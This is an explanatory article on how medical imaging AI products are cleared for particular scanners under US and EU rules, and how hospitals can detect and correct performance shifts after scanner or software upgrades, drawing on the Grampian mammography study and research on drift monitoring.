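The broadest claims cover any image of a certain type. The FDA's indications for BriefCase-Triage, which flags unexpected blood clots in the lungs, define its input as contrast-enhanced images that include the lungs, from patients aged 18 or older. A buyer has to look in the clearance summary for the scanners used in testing.

Other claims list manufacturers. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records, describes a brain CT triage product validated on images from Toshiba, GE, Siemens, Philips and Canon scanners. The test set had 366 cases, or about 73 per manufacturer if they were evenly split. A list of manufacturers also omits settings such as the reconstruction kernel, which made a large difference to the lung nodule detector in Mao's study.

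A more specific claim includes the scanner model and settings. The FDA's summary for ArteraAI Prostate, which estimates the risk that prostate cancer will spread, describes a workflow using the Philips Ultra Fast scanner at 40x magnification.

The narrowest claims cover a fixed combination of scanner and software. Paige Prostate, for example, requires the Philips scanner and the FullFocus viewing program. A hospital can easily check whether it has this combination, but may have to wait for new authorization if it replaces either part.

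### Three US clearances compared

A broad compatibility claim can rest on less evidence per scanner than a narrow one. The table compares three products using Innolitics' records, including *SubtleHD-CT (1.x)* and *Paige Prostate*.

| | SubtleHD-CT | Annalise Enterprise | Paige Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduces noise in CT images | Prioritizes urgent CT scans | Marks suspected cancer on biopsy slides |
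| Scanners listed | "Various" manufacturers, with phantom tests on GE, Siemens and Canon | GE, NeuroLogica, Siemens and Toshiba in the test data | Philips Ultra Fast Scanner |
| Test cases | 270 clinical cases | 2,027 | 728 for accuracy, 527 for a study with pathologists |

Innolitics reports that Annalise's test cases came from five US hospital networks and that 1,050 of the cases had slices more than 1.5 mm and up to 5 mm thick. The description lists the four scanner manufacturers but does not give the number of cases for each. A hospital with a NeuroLogica scanner would need to ask how many cases came from that manufacturer's scanners.

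Paige Prostate's developers trained it on 33,543 slide images from an Aperio AT2 scanner, but its indications for use do not cover that scanner. A buyer therefore cannot infer from the training data which equipment the FDA has authorized. For the accuracy study, the company scanned all 728 slides on one Philips scanner. Sensitivity was 94.5% and specificity was 94.0%.

Specificity was 96.7% on slides prepared at the company's main study site and 91.9% on slides from 217 other sites. All the slides went through the same machine, so the scanner cannot explain this gap, and buying the required scanner would not close it. The FDA's summary suggests that differences in patients and slide preparation explain the gap, and it attributes the false alarms to pen marks, blur from uneven tissue thickness and other artifacts.

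The company also scanned 35 cancer slides and 36 benign slides repeatedly. When three operators each scanned the slides on a different scanner, the software classified all 35 cancer slides correctly on every scanner, but only 30 of the benign slides. When one operator scanned the benign slides three times on one scanner, the software classified 32 correctly every time, so much of the inconsistency arose without a change of scanner. The test was too small to rule out a modest scanner effect, and all three scanners were at the same institution.

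The FDA's special controls for this type of pathology software require manufacturers to list the necessary scanners in the labeling, test the software with multiple input devices, and, where applicable, summarize results by scanning equipment. These controls apply to later products of the same type, but not to all imaging AI.

### How often manufacturers disclose results by scanner

Few AI vendors publish results for each make of scanner. Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, examined the package inserts of 20 radiology AI products approved in Japan. Only three (15%) gave results by scanner manufacturer, and none gave results by hospital.

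One of the three was a Siemens product that detects lung nodules on CT, tested on 232 cases:

| Scanner manufacturer | Sensitivity | False positives per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 69% | 2.9 |
| GE | 65% | 2.0 |
| Philips | 67% | 1.5 |
| Canon | 69% | 1.3 |

The product had the most false positives on its own manufacturer's scanners. Sensitivity was the same on Siemens and Canon scanners, but radiologists would have had more than twice as many false alarms to dismiss on Siemens. The cases came from five US institutions and two public databases, so differences between patients may explain some of the gap. Even so, a buyer can learn more from this table than from the overall sensitivity of 67.7%.

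US reviews have used broader categories. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025, excluded 586 for lacking relevant evidence, and analyzed the remaining 519. Of these, 174 (33.5%) documented validation across several cohorts, institutions or devices, or on external data. If none of the excluded summaries documented such validation, the share of all summaries is about 16%. This category also includes products tested at several hospitals with identical scanners, so the share tested on different scanners may be lower.

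Basic study details are often missing too. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that, of the summaries for 691 devices, 46.7% gave a sample size and 18.4% gave the study locations. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, found that, of the summaries for 717 radiology devices, 29% reported clinical testing and 5% reported prospective testing. A manufacturer may have given the FDA data that the public summary omits, so missing information does not prove that the manufacturer skipped the test.

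Published studies can fill some of the gaps. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed papers on 173 products sold in Europe. In their 2020 analysis, 25% of studies had data from several scanner manufacturers, compared with 34% of the papers added by 2023. In pathology, *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* found that about two thirds of the studies that reported their equipment used only one scanner platform.

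### How a manufacturer adds a scanner

Under FDA rules, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if a change to a device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. If the manufacturer concludes that the change could not, it can document its reasoning internally instead of submitting a new 510(k). A scanner may therefore appear in the instructions for use without a new public summary.

A predetermined change control plan offers another route. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the product. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission if it follows the plan, as an FDA webinar explains. The FDA issued *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) as final guidance in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. According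 to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, the August version describes three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes, such as support for a second slide scanner.
2. The modification protocol sets out the data, tests and acceptance criteria.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

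In an illustrative plan, the manufacturer scans the same slides on the old and new scanners. It may add the new one only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for agreement is above 90%. If the software's results agree for 95 of 100 slides, the lower end is about 89%, so the new scanner fails. If they agree for 190 of 200, it is about 91%, so the scanner passes. A buyer therefore needs to know the sample size as well as the percentage. High agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because the software can make the same mistake on both scanners.

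ArteraAI Prostate has such a plan. Its indications cover the scanners the FDA has authorized it for and 510(k)-cleared scanners that pass the plan's assessment. The original reproducibility study tested 52 samples at three laboratories, using only Philips Ultra Fast scanners. A hospital with another scanner therefore has to check the current instructions for use and ask for the results of that scanner's assessment.

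Predetermined change control plans are still uncommon. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint, found them for 34 of 870 radiology AI devices through April 2026. Wider compatibility was one of the most common planned changes. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or the drop in performance that would trigger retraining.

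The FDA database has a field showing whether a product has an authorized predetermined change control plan, as in the entry for Clarius Prostate AI. But for 9 of the 34 devices, the database and the public summary did not match, so buyers should check both. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the FDA recommends that the public summary include the planned changes, test methods, performance requirements and means of informing users.

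### The EU rules

Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer whose product works with other equipment to ensure that the whole combination is safe and performs as specified. The label or instructions for use must state any restrictions on the combination. Pathology software falls under a parallel regulation for in vitro diagnostics. An independent organization called a notified body reviews most diagnostic software before the software can carry the CE mark, but Antonissen and colleagues note that the clinical evidence submitted for this review is not public. European buyers therefore depend more on the instructions for use, published studies and the vendor's answers.

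A claim in a US clearance may not apply in Europe. Sectra's *Paige Prostate Detect* lists separate intended uses for the two markets. The US version shows one suspicious location, while the EU version also provides a heatmap.

If a manufacturer adds a scanner, the change may count as significant and require a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the European Commission's proposal would introduce change control plans similar to those in the US. Until lawmakers adopt it, manufacturers must agree on such changes with their notified body under the current rules.

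The EU AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, which includes most diagnostic software. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the manufacturer defined it in advance and documented it in the original assessment. Article 13 also requires instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy, which could include a particular scanner or protocol.

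Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

### What clearance does not establish at a given hospital

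A 510(k) clearance establishes that a product is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* points out that it does not show that two current products give comparable results or that patients benefit. A clearance also doesn't show how accurate the product is with a hospital's own scanners, protocols and patients.

Software that supports a manufacturer's machines may not work equally well on all of them at one operating threshold. One mammography product had been trained on images from a manufacturer's machines but needed a new threshold for another of that manufacturer's models. Clearance also does not establish how many of a hospital's examinations the software will reject.

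The absence of safety reports is also weak evidence. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because this is not a reportable event. If a new scanner causes more false alarms, radiologists may dismiss them without anyone filing a report.

### Questions for the vendor

- **Which scanner models and software versions did you test, and what were the results on each?** The vendor should give the number of diseased and healthy cases, as well as sensitivity and the false positive rate at the threshold the hospital will use. An AUC for all scanners together is not enough.
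- **Which protocols do you support?** For CT, the answer should include the kernel, slice thickness, reconstruction method and use of contrast agent. For pathology, it should include the stain, magnification and file format.
- **What does the software do with unsupported input?** The hospital can check that it refuses such examinations by sending it a scan from an unlisted machine or a file without the required header fields.
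- **Which scanners have you added since the original clearance?** The vendor should explain whether it used a new submission, a change control plan or its own internal assessment, and share the test results.
- **Who has to notify whom about changes?** The contract can require the vendor to announce changes to the model, threshold or supported equipment in advance, and to supply new results for the affected scanners. The hospital may have to report scanner upgrades in return, so its imaging department needs to know about that duty before the next service visit.

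## Keeping a model valid when scanners are upgraded or replaced

The results of a hospital's test of a product on its own scanners apply to those scanners as they are at the time. A scanner stays in service for years, and its manufacturer may change its software several times. The best-documented example of the consequences comes from a breast screening service in Grampian, Scotland.

### The Grampian mammography study

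In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested Mia, a commercial cancer detection system from Kheiron, on 55,916 screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019. All the images came from five Hologic machines of the same model, and the version of Mia stayed the same throughout. In routine practice, the screening service had recalled 5.0% of the women for further tests and found 450 cancers.

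The first problem was the vendor's preset threshold of 0.1117, at which Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, even though it ranked the cases very well (AUC 0.95). The vendor, Kheiron, had trained and tested Mia on images from Hologic machines but had not evaluated it on this model of machine. An upgrade cannot explain the problem, because only 18% of the examinations took place after one, and even if Mia had recalled every woman in that group, it would still have recalled about 36% of the others.

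The second problem appeared after Kheiron calculated a new threshold of 0.2938 from local examinations. The researchers applied it and found that the monthly recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, at different times. The image headers showed that each jump coincided with that machine's software upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
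| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

A sudden change in the women is an unlikely explanation because the human readers' results stayed stable and the machines received the new software at different times, one around September 2016 and the other three between February and May 2019.

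Kheiron then set separate thresholds of 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. The next table shows the results on 45,444 examinations that were not used to set them.

| | Preset threshold | New thresholds | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |

With the new thresholds, Mia would have recalled 16,033 fewer women but missed 21 more of the 303 cancers. It would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancer was diagnosed between screening rounds. Its recall rate was still too high for it to work alone, because British standards require a rate below 9% after two readers and arbitration. The vendor recommends using Mia with a human reader.

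The study covers one product at one center. Most of the examinations with version 1.8 came from the machine that was upgraded in 2016, so the results for that version partly describe a single machine. With the new thresholds, specificity for version 1.8 was 87.3%, close to that of the other versions, but its test data included only 31 cancers. The researchers had no images of the same women under both versions and reported one AUC for all examinations, so the upgrade may also have made Mia's ranking worse without the study showing it.

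### Why scores reveal a change before accuracy does

A biopsy result takes time, and a cancer that screening missed may not come to light for years. The AI's score is available at once for every examination, so a hospital can follow the share of examinations that the AI flags. A control chart plots this share for successive groups of examinations and marks the range expected from chance. For a usual rate p and groups of n examinations, the common three-sigma limits are

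p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the AI usually flags 11% of examinations, near the middle of the Grampian range before the upgrade. For 200 examinations, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points and the chart's limits are 4.4% and 17.6%. If an upgrade raises the true rate to 30%, the next 200 examinations will almost certainly exceed the upper limit. With no change, about one group in 500 would exceed it. The chart would have detected the change in Grampian, where Mia's lowest monthly rate after the upgrade was 79 recalls among 332 women, or 23.8%. The upper limit for a group of that size is 16.2%.

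At the study's rate of 8 cancers per 1,000 examinations, those 200 examinations contain fewer than two cancers, so a similar chart for sensitivity needs far more data. With 100 cancers, which would take about 12,400 examinations, the chart's lower limit would be 81%, so it would detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% only about half the time. Detecting that fall almost every time would take about 600 cancers. A Grampian machine performed about 310 examinations a month on average, so collecting 200 examinations would take about three weeks, and collecting 100 cancers would take more than three years.

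The chart is less sensitive to small changes. If the flag rate rises from 11% to 14%, only about 7% of groups of 200 will exceed the limit. Using groups of 1,000 lowers the limit to 14.0%, but they take longer to collect. The flag rate can also stay the same while the AI flags the wrong patients, so the hospital still has to check accuracy as diagnoses come in.

### Upgrades during long-running MRI studies

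Studies that follow people for years often have to replace or upgrade a scanner partway through. In *Measurement Variability Following MRI System Upgrade*, Potvin, Khademi and colleagues (2019) scanned three healthy men before and after three sites upgraded their Siemens Trio scanners to the Prisma-fit. Within three to five months, the measured volumes of some deep brain regions rose by up to 8.5% and those of some cortical regions by up to 6.4%. For comparison, they cite tissue loss of 1.9% a year in Alzheimer's disease. The measured volume of white matter lesions fell by about 45%, from 124% to 68% of each man's average. One site also changed the type of head coil, so the scanner itself may not explain all of the difference.

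Another upgrade had the opposite effect on measured brain volume. *Brain atrophy measurement over a MRI scanner change in multiple sclerosis* describes a move from a 1.5 tesla to a 3 tesla Siemens scanner, after which the brains of 26 healthy people appeared 3.4% smaller. The researchers used this figure to correct the scans of 20 patients, whose brains appeared 4.1% smaller. The remaining 0.7% is about how much brain volume people with multiple sclerosis lose in a year. If the two scans were only a few months apart, the scanner change may have affected patients more than healthy people, which would make the correction too small.

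Small test groups can miss an important effect of a scanner upgrade. In *Brain MRI detects early-stage alterations and disease progression in Friedreich ataxia*, five volunteers scanned before and after a Trio-to-Prisma upgrade showed little change in most measurements. But among the study's participants, the cerebellum appeared to shrink by 0.7% a year when both scans came from the same scanner and to grow by 1.3% a year when the upgrade fell between them.

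Five volunteers are too few to estimate the average change precisely. For example, if the before-and-after differences have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the 95% confidence interval for the average change is ±1.9 percentage points with five volunteers and ±0.7 with 20.

Some upgrades have only a small effect. *Quantitative and qualitative assessment of structural magnetic resonance imaging data* found average differences in cortical thickness below 5% and described this as high reproducibility. However, a difference of a few percent could hide a year or more of disease progression.

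### What drift monitors miss, and their false alarms

More elaborate monitors compare whole distributions rather than a single rate. An output monitor compares the model's recent scores with earlier ones, and an input monitor compares recent images with earlier ones, usually through their embeddings, so neither needs diagnoses.

Output monitors and input monitors detect different changes. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* tested both with a network that rates breast density, by changing the mix of mammography machines in the test data. With 250 examinations, the output monitor detected 25% of these changes, while all but one of the input monitors detected at least 80%. When the researchers changed the frequency of disease or dense breasts, output monitors did better and input monitors missed more than half of the changes on average.

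Combining the monitors can also help identify the cause of an alarm. The software estimates the new disease frequency from the scores and resamples the earlier images to match it. If the embeddings then match, a change in disease frequency explains the alarm. If they still differ, the images have changed. With 500 test images, or 250 mammography examinations, this method correctly identified scanner changes 89% of the time on average. But it cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, because both change the images.

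*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest radiographs from a Canadian hospital group. When COVID-19 arrived, a combined monitor raised an alarm after a delay, but the average AUC of the study's 14-disease model barely changed. In simulations, adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 triggered the monitor. A hospital could therefore get an alarm after opening a student clinic, even if its scanners had not changed.

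Kore and colleagues also found that 500 images were too few to detect even a large increase in the share of men. Some monitors in the dataset shift study detected similar changes in the sex ratio with only 250 images, possibly because they used a different kind of embedding. A hospital should therefore test a monitor on known changes in its own images before relying on it.

A monitor can raise an alarm even when the model is as accurate as before. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the embeddings of chest radiographs without changing the model's outputs. The input monitor raised an alarm in all six tests and the output monitor in none. In a second experiment with two other networks, they shifted the outputs instead. The output monitor detected all four of the larger shifts, and the input monitor detected none.

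They also simulated 30 changes to the images, such as blur and noise. The change in the average predicted probability was the best indicator of how much less accurate the probabilities had become, but it predicted losses in AUC poorly. A stable average probability therefore does not guarantee that the model still ranks patients correctly. The changes were artificial, and the two main networks had AUCs of only 0.71 and 0.73 on these images, so the results may not apply to a good clinical product.

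### Before an upgrade

The hospital needs an inventory of every scanner that sends images to the AI, with its model, software version, main protocols and current threshold. The pipeline can compare each new image's header with this inventory and hold back the result if the software version is not listed. Some setting changes do not appear in the header, so the charts are still necessary.

Service contracts should require notice of any upgrade, including one that the manufacturer describes as minor. The hospital can then ask whether the AI vendor has tested the new version. The hospital should upgrade one machine first and leave the others unchanged for a few weeks. In Grampian, the different upgrade dates made the cause easy to recognize.

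Scans from before the upgrade are hard to replace afterward, so the hospital has to plan any comparison in advance:

- **MRI and ultrasound:** Staff can scan the same volunteers before and after, ideally including some patients. Ultrasound volunteers should have the same operator both times.
- **Pathology:** The laboratory can rescan stored slides.
- **CT and mammography:** Repeat scans would expose people to extra radiation. If the hospital has saved the raw data, the manufacturer may be able to process the same examinations with both software versions.
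- **Replacement scanners:** The old and new machines can run side by side for a few weeks, with staff sending each patient to whichever is free.

The reference cases used to check the software between scanner and model cannot replace these comparisons, because they are stored files and will still give the expected scores after a scanner upgrade.

### Reading the charts and suspending the AI

The hospital should keep a separate chart for each device and start a new one with each software version. If the rate rises from 11% to 30% on only one of five equally busy machines, the overall rate rises to just 14.8%, which would usually stay within the limits with 200 examinations in total.

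| Pattern | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| One device changes suddenly | Scanner upgrade or new setting | Software version, service log and sample images |
| All devices change on the same day | AI update or pipeline error | Reference cases |
| All devices change gradually | Change in patients or referrals | Age, reason for referral and human recall rate |
| Images change but scores do not | A harmless difference or worse ranking | Accuracy on cases with known diagnoses |

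The hospital should set written criteria for suspending the AI in advance. After a planned upgrade, the safest rule is to hide the AI's results for that scanner until there are enough examinations from it to fill the first group on the chart. The AI can keep running in the background to provide scores for the comparison. After an unexpected alarm, the hospital can suspend the AI on the affected scanner and keep using it on the others.

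How urgent this is depends on what the AI does. If it only adds a second opinion, a high flag rate mainly takes up radiologists' time. If fewer people look at images with low scores, a flag rate below the lower limit is more dangerous because cancers may go unseen. In that case, radiologists should also review the examinations that the AI has cleared since the upgrade.

### Setting a new threshold

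Kheiron chose each Grampian threshold to make sensitivity and specificity as close to equal as possible, which required confirmed diagnoses. The calibration set for version 1.7 had 9,672 examinations with 118 cancers, and the set for version 1.8 had 6,341 with 97. There were so few cancers after the upgrade that the researchers had to supply 35 extra cancer cases. For version 1.8, Kheiron also had to count women as cancer-free without waiting for their next screening three years later. Even with 97 cancers, a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

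The hospital or vendor can work faster, and without diagnoses, by mapping the new scores onto the old distribution, as Roschewitz and colleagues did for mammography machines from different manufacturers. They also simulated a software upgrade by sharpening the images, which immediately upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity. Remapping each week's scores using the previous two weeks' examinations quickly restored it. About 250 examinations from the changed machine were enough, and 500 gave more stable results. Unlike changing the threshold alone, mapping the scores also keeps the probabilities meaningful.

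The method assumes that the AI still ranks patients as well as it did before the upgrade and that the disease is about as common. Suppose a clinic starts receiving sicker patients in the same month as the upgrade, and the share of patients who should be flagged rises from 10% to 15%. Remapping would force the share flagged back to 10%, and the AI would miss some of the additional disease. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore suggest waiting a few days between detecting a change and correcting it, so that someone can look for other causes.

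The two methods work well in sequence. The hospital can use a remapped score or provisional threshold after a few hundred examinations, then confirm it once enough diagnoses are available. But it should not change a regulated product's threshold on its own, because the vendor has to make or approve the change, possibly under an authorized change control plan. De Vries and colleagues say that many centers lack the data or expertise to recalibrate, and they suggest national datasets for this purpose.

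### Updates of the AI itself

An AI update changes the scores even if the images stay the same. It is easier to test than a scanner upgrade, because the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored examinations from every scanner before switching. If the new version does worse, the vendor may be able to restore the old one.

The trade site AuntMinnieEurope reported on a Norwegian study that compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 screening examinations. The share of screen-detected cancers with the highest risk score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. Among the 200 cancers diagnosed between screenings, the share hardly changed (45% and 44.5%), although 23 individual scores rose and 24 fell. The article does not report how many women without cancer received the highest score from each version, so the increase could come from better ranking, from assigning the highest score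 more often, or both.

After an AI update, every scanner needs a new baseline and possibly a new threshold, whereas a scanner upgrade affects only the upgraded machines. The hospital should leave several weeks between the two kinds of change, because if both happen in the same week, staff cannot tell from the charts which one changed the scores.
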